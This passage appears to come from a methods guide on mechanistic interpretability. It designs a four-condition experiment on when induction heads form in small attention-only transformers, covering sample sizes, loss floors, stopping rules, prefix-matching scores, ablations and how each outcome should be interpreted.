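For five runs, this bound is 45%, so a head that appears in none of them could still form almost half the time. The bound falls to 14% after 20 runs without the head, and below 5% after 59. Likewise, a head that forms in all five runs could still be missing from up to 45% of future runs.

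Five runs per condition are enough to detect a large and consistent effect, but a single exception can make the result non-significant. If the head forms in four of five runs in condition A and none in condition B, Fisher's exact test, which compares the two proportions, gives p = 0.048. This is significant for a single planned comparison but not for six. If the head's true rate in condition A is 80%, the chance that all five runs have it is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten runs per condition, seven successes against none are significant even with six comparisons, and the chance of at least seven is 88%.

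If both conditions use the same five seeds, the models form pairs, and the test should only swap the condition labels within each pair. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Reaching significance after correcting for six comparisons takes eight pairs. Shared seeds remove differences due to the starting weights, which helps when a researcher can train that many pairs. With only five runs per condition, it is better to give every run its own seed.

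### A design with four conditions

The following design tests whether an induction head forms because the data contain repeated tokens, because those tokens repeat in the same order, or because the repeat can occur anywhere. The example has no results, so all its numbers are calculations or proposed settings.

Every sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, with no start tokens or separators. The generator chooses each new token independently, with equal probabilities.

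| Condition | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 64 independent tokens |
| Fixed copy | The 20 tokens at positions 9–28 occur again, in order, at positions 37–56 |
| Moving copy | A 20-token segment occurs twice, in order, at positions that vary between sequences |
| Shuffled copy | The tokens at positions 9–28 occur again at positions 37–56, in a new random order |

The fixed copy has eight random tokens before the first segment, eight between the segments and eight after the second. In the moving copy, the generator divides the same 24 tokens among those three gaps, choosing each of the 325 possible arrangements equally often, so each gap still averages eight tokens. No single distance is common enough for a useful shortcut, since the most common one, 20 positions, occurs in only one sequence in 13.

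All four conditions have the same vocabulary, length, token frequencies and loss mask, which covers all 63 predictions. Their predictability still differs.

### The loss floors

The expected loss on a new token is at least ln 1,024 = 6.931 nats, since all 1,024 tokens are equally likely. In the random condition this applies to all 63 predictions, so the minimum expected loss per prediction is 6.93 nats.

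With a fixed copy, a model that copies by position can predict all 20 repeated tokens. The other 43 predictions remain random, which gives

43 × 6.931 / 63 = 4.73

A model that matches content can't predict the first token of the copy, because the token before it is new. It can predict the other 19. If it uses position only to know when to start and stop matching, its floor is

44 × 6.931 / 63 = 4.84

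The two strategies differ in loss only at position 36. The average loss differs by only 0.11, but the difference is clear in a plot of the loss at each position. A low loss at position 36 shows that the model predicts the first copied token by position, though it could still predict the other 19 by matching content.

With a moving copy, the content strategy again starts from 4.84, but an induction head doesn't know where the copy ends. At each of the 20 copied tokens, it finds an earlier match, and the token that followed the match comes next in 19 cases out of 20. Its best policy is to give that token a probability of 95%. The added uncertainty is

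20 × (−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05) / 63 ≈ 0.06

The floor for this simple strategy is therefore about 4.90. A model that used everything about the layout could do better, because every copy has 20 tokens and the start of the copy can be predicted more often than chance. Its floor would be (43 × 6.931 + ln 325) / 63, or 4.82.

In the shuffled copy, the model can know which 20 tokens are coming but not their order. The first has 20 possible values, the second has 19, and so on, so the floor is

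(43 × 6.931 + ln 20 + ln 19 + … + ln 1) / 63 = 5.40

A model that predicts from the right set but doesn't rule out tokens it has already seen in the second segment has a loss of ln 20 on each prediction there, and its overall loss floor is 5.68.

These calculations ignore chance repeats, which are tokens the generator happens to choose twice. A sequence with 44 independently chosen tokens contains about 0.9 matching pairs on average. Chance repeats don't affect the floors for random tokens or for copying by position, but they can cause errors in a model that matches content, adding a few hundredths of a nat to its loss. For exact values, the researcher can write each strategy as a short program and run it on a large sample.

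### Predicted heads

The model has a width of 512, a learned vector for each position, and two attention-only layers with eight 64-dimensional heads each. Apart from its vocabulary and context length, it is close to one of the architectures that Bali and colleagues trained 50 times.

| Condition | Predicted heads | Rival solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | None with a useful function | None |
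| Fixed copy | A head that attends 27 positions back from positions 36–55 and copies the token there | A previous-token head and an induction head |
| Moving copy | A previous-token head and an induction head | A duplicate-token head that copies a position, and a second head that attends one place after it |
| Shuffled copy | A head that attends evenly to positions 9–28 and raises those tokens' logits, and one that attends to the second segment so far and lowers them | The first of these heads alone |

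The prediction for the fixed copy is the least certain, because both solutions can predict almost all of the repeated tokens and the theory of Kawata and colleagues covers a simpler model. That theory does suggest that a single fixed layout strongly favours the positional solution.

No condition contains fixed pairs of tokens that a model could memorise, which removes another possible explanation for a missing induction head. Musat and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that memorised pairs reduce the training signal for the induction circuit to roughly the share of examples that cannot be solved from memory.

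### The runs and the stopping rule

The main experiment has five runs in each of the four conditions, or 20 in total, each with its own seed. All use AdamW with the same learning rate and weight decay, and each batch contains 256 new sequences. After a short warm-up the learning rate stays constant, so the researcher can extend the runs without changing the schedule.

First, the researcher trains one pilot model per condition, with seeds not used in the main experiment. A model has learned its task when its loss on new sequences is within 0.1 nats of the highest floor listed for its condition. That means 4.94 for the fixed copy, 5.00 for the moving copy and 5.78 for the shuffled copy. If a pilot never reaches its threshold, the researcher changes the recipe for every condition before the main runs.

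All 20 models then train for three times as many updates as the slowest pilot needed. This includes the random-token models, although their loss can't stay below its starting value of about 6.93. If a model in any other condition still hasn't learned its task, the researcher doubles the length of all 20 runs, but only once. The researcher reports any model that still falls short as a failure to learn, and doesn't replace it with a run from a seed that succeeds. Saved checkpoints show whether a head formed earlier and then disappeared.

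### The scores

The main measurement is the highest prefix-matching score of any head in a model. The probe is a random string of 32 tokens shown twice, which uses the same 64 positions as training. A purely positional head from the fixed copy would get a perfect score if the repeated string were 28 tokens long.

The score covers positions 37 to 55, where matching content was useful to the fixed-copy models during training. Including other positions could lower the score of a head that learned to match content only in this range. A head with uniform attention would score about 0.02. The researcher counts a head as an induction head if it scores at least 0.5 and raises the logit of the token it attends to, and also reports counts at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. The researcher also needs to score every model for previous-token and duplicate-token heads, and on sequences from its own condition.

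A behavioural test shows whether a model copies by position or by content. In a fixed-copy sequence, the researcher moves the second segment four places later, to positions 41–60. A model that matches content still predicts the right tokens, but a head that always attends 27 positions back copies the token four places after the correct one. The test should use predictions made at positions 41 to 51, where the positional head would still copy from the first segment.

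Each model contributes one value of the main measurement to the six permutation tests. The other scores help explain the result, but choosing the most impressive one after seeing the results would invalidate the correction for six comparisons.

### The ablations

The researcher replaces each candidate head's output with that head's average output at the same position, and measures the loss on repeated tokens and on the other tokens. Because several heads may do the same job, they should also ablate all the candidates together, then keep one second-layer head at a time while ablating the other seven.

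As a control, the researcher should ablate equally large sets of other heads from the same layer, averaging the results over as many sets as each model allows. A single random set can be misleading. Xu originally reported 36% accuracy on an induction test after removing one random set of heads from Pythia 1B, but accuracy averaged 8% over eight more random sets.

Ablating the previous-token head should also weaken the induction head's attention to the right token. If it doesn't, another first-layer head may be doing the same job, or the model may be using the duplicate-token circuit. The researcher then repeats the main ablation using resampling.

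### What each outcome would mean

Every conclusion in the table applies to this architecture and training recipe.

| Outcome | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Induction heads in all five moving-copy models and in no others, and ablating them stops the copying | Varying the position of an ordered copy makes induction heads more likely. They could still form in up to 45% of runs in each of the other conditions. |
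| Induction heads in all the fixed-copy and moving-copy models and in none of the others | An ordered copy is enough to produce them, even when a positional shortcut is available. |
| Induction heads in two of the five fixed-copy models | The seed affects which solution forms. The true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so estimating it takes more runs. |
| Moving-copy models reach the expected loss, but no head has a high prefix-matching score | The models copy in another way. The duplicate-token circuit is the first alternative to test. |
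| Moving-copy models stay near a loss of 6.93 | Training failed, so the result is not evidence about which heads the task produces. |
| Induction heads in the shuffled-copy models | Repetition in the same order is not necessary. Ablation can show whether the heads help to predict the set of repeated tokens. |
| High scores in the random-token models | The scores may reflect the starting weights or the probe, or the generator may have a fault. |
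| A previous-token head without an induction head | The attention pattern alone doesn't show an induction circuit. The head may have another function or none. |

If the first outcome occurs, the difference between fixed and moving copies still has two possible causes, because moving the copy changes both the absolute positions of the segments and the distance between them. A further condition could move the segments together, keeping them 28 positions apart. If induction heads failed to form in that condition, varying the absolute positions would not be enough to produce them reliably, and the varying distance would be the more likely cause. The condition would need new runs and would have to be included in the correction for multiple comparisons.

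An explanation for an unexpected head should be tested on new models. Suppose two shuffled-copy models each have a head with a score of 0.6. The researcher might suspect that the head forms because any earlier token from the first segment is a better guess than a random token. Those two models can't confirm the idea, since they suggested it. The researcher should write down the head's expected pattern and effect, then train ten new shuffled-copy models and test the prediction on them.

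A high score in the random-token condition calls for a different check. If the head had a similar score before training, the starting weights explain it. If the score rose during training, the researcher can ablate the head and measure the loss on new random sequences. No head can lower the average loss below 6.93 on truly random tokens. If the model's loss is below this on a large new sample, it has learned an unintended pattern in the generator's output, and the researcher needs to fix the generator and repeat all the runs that used it.
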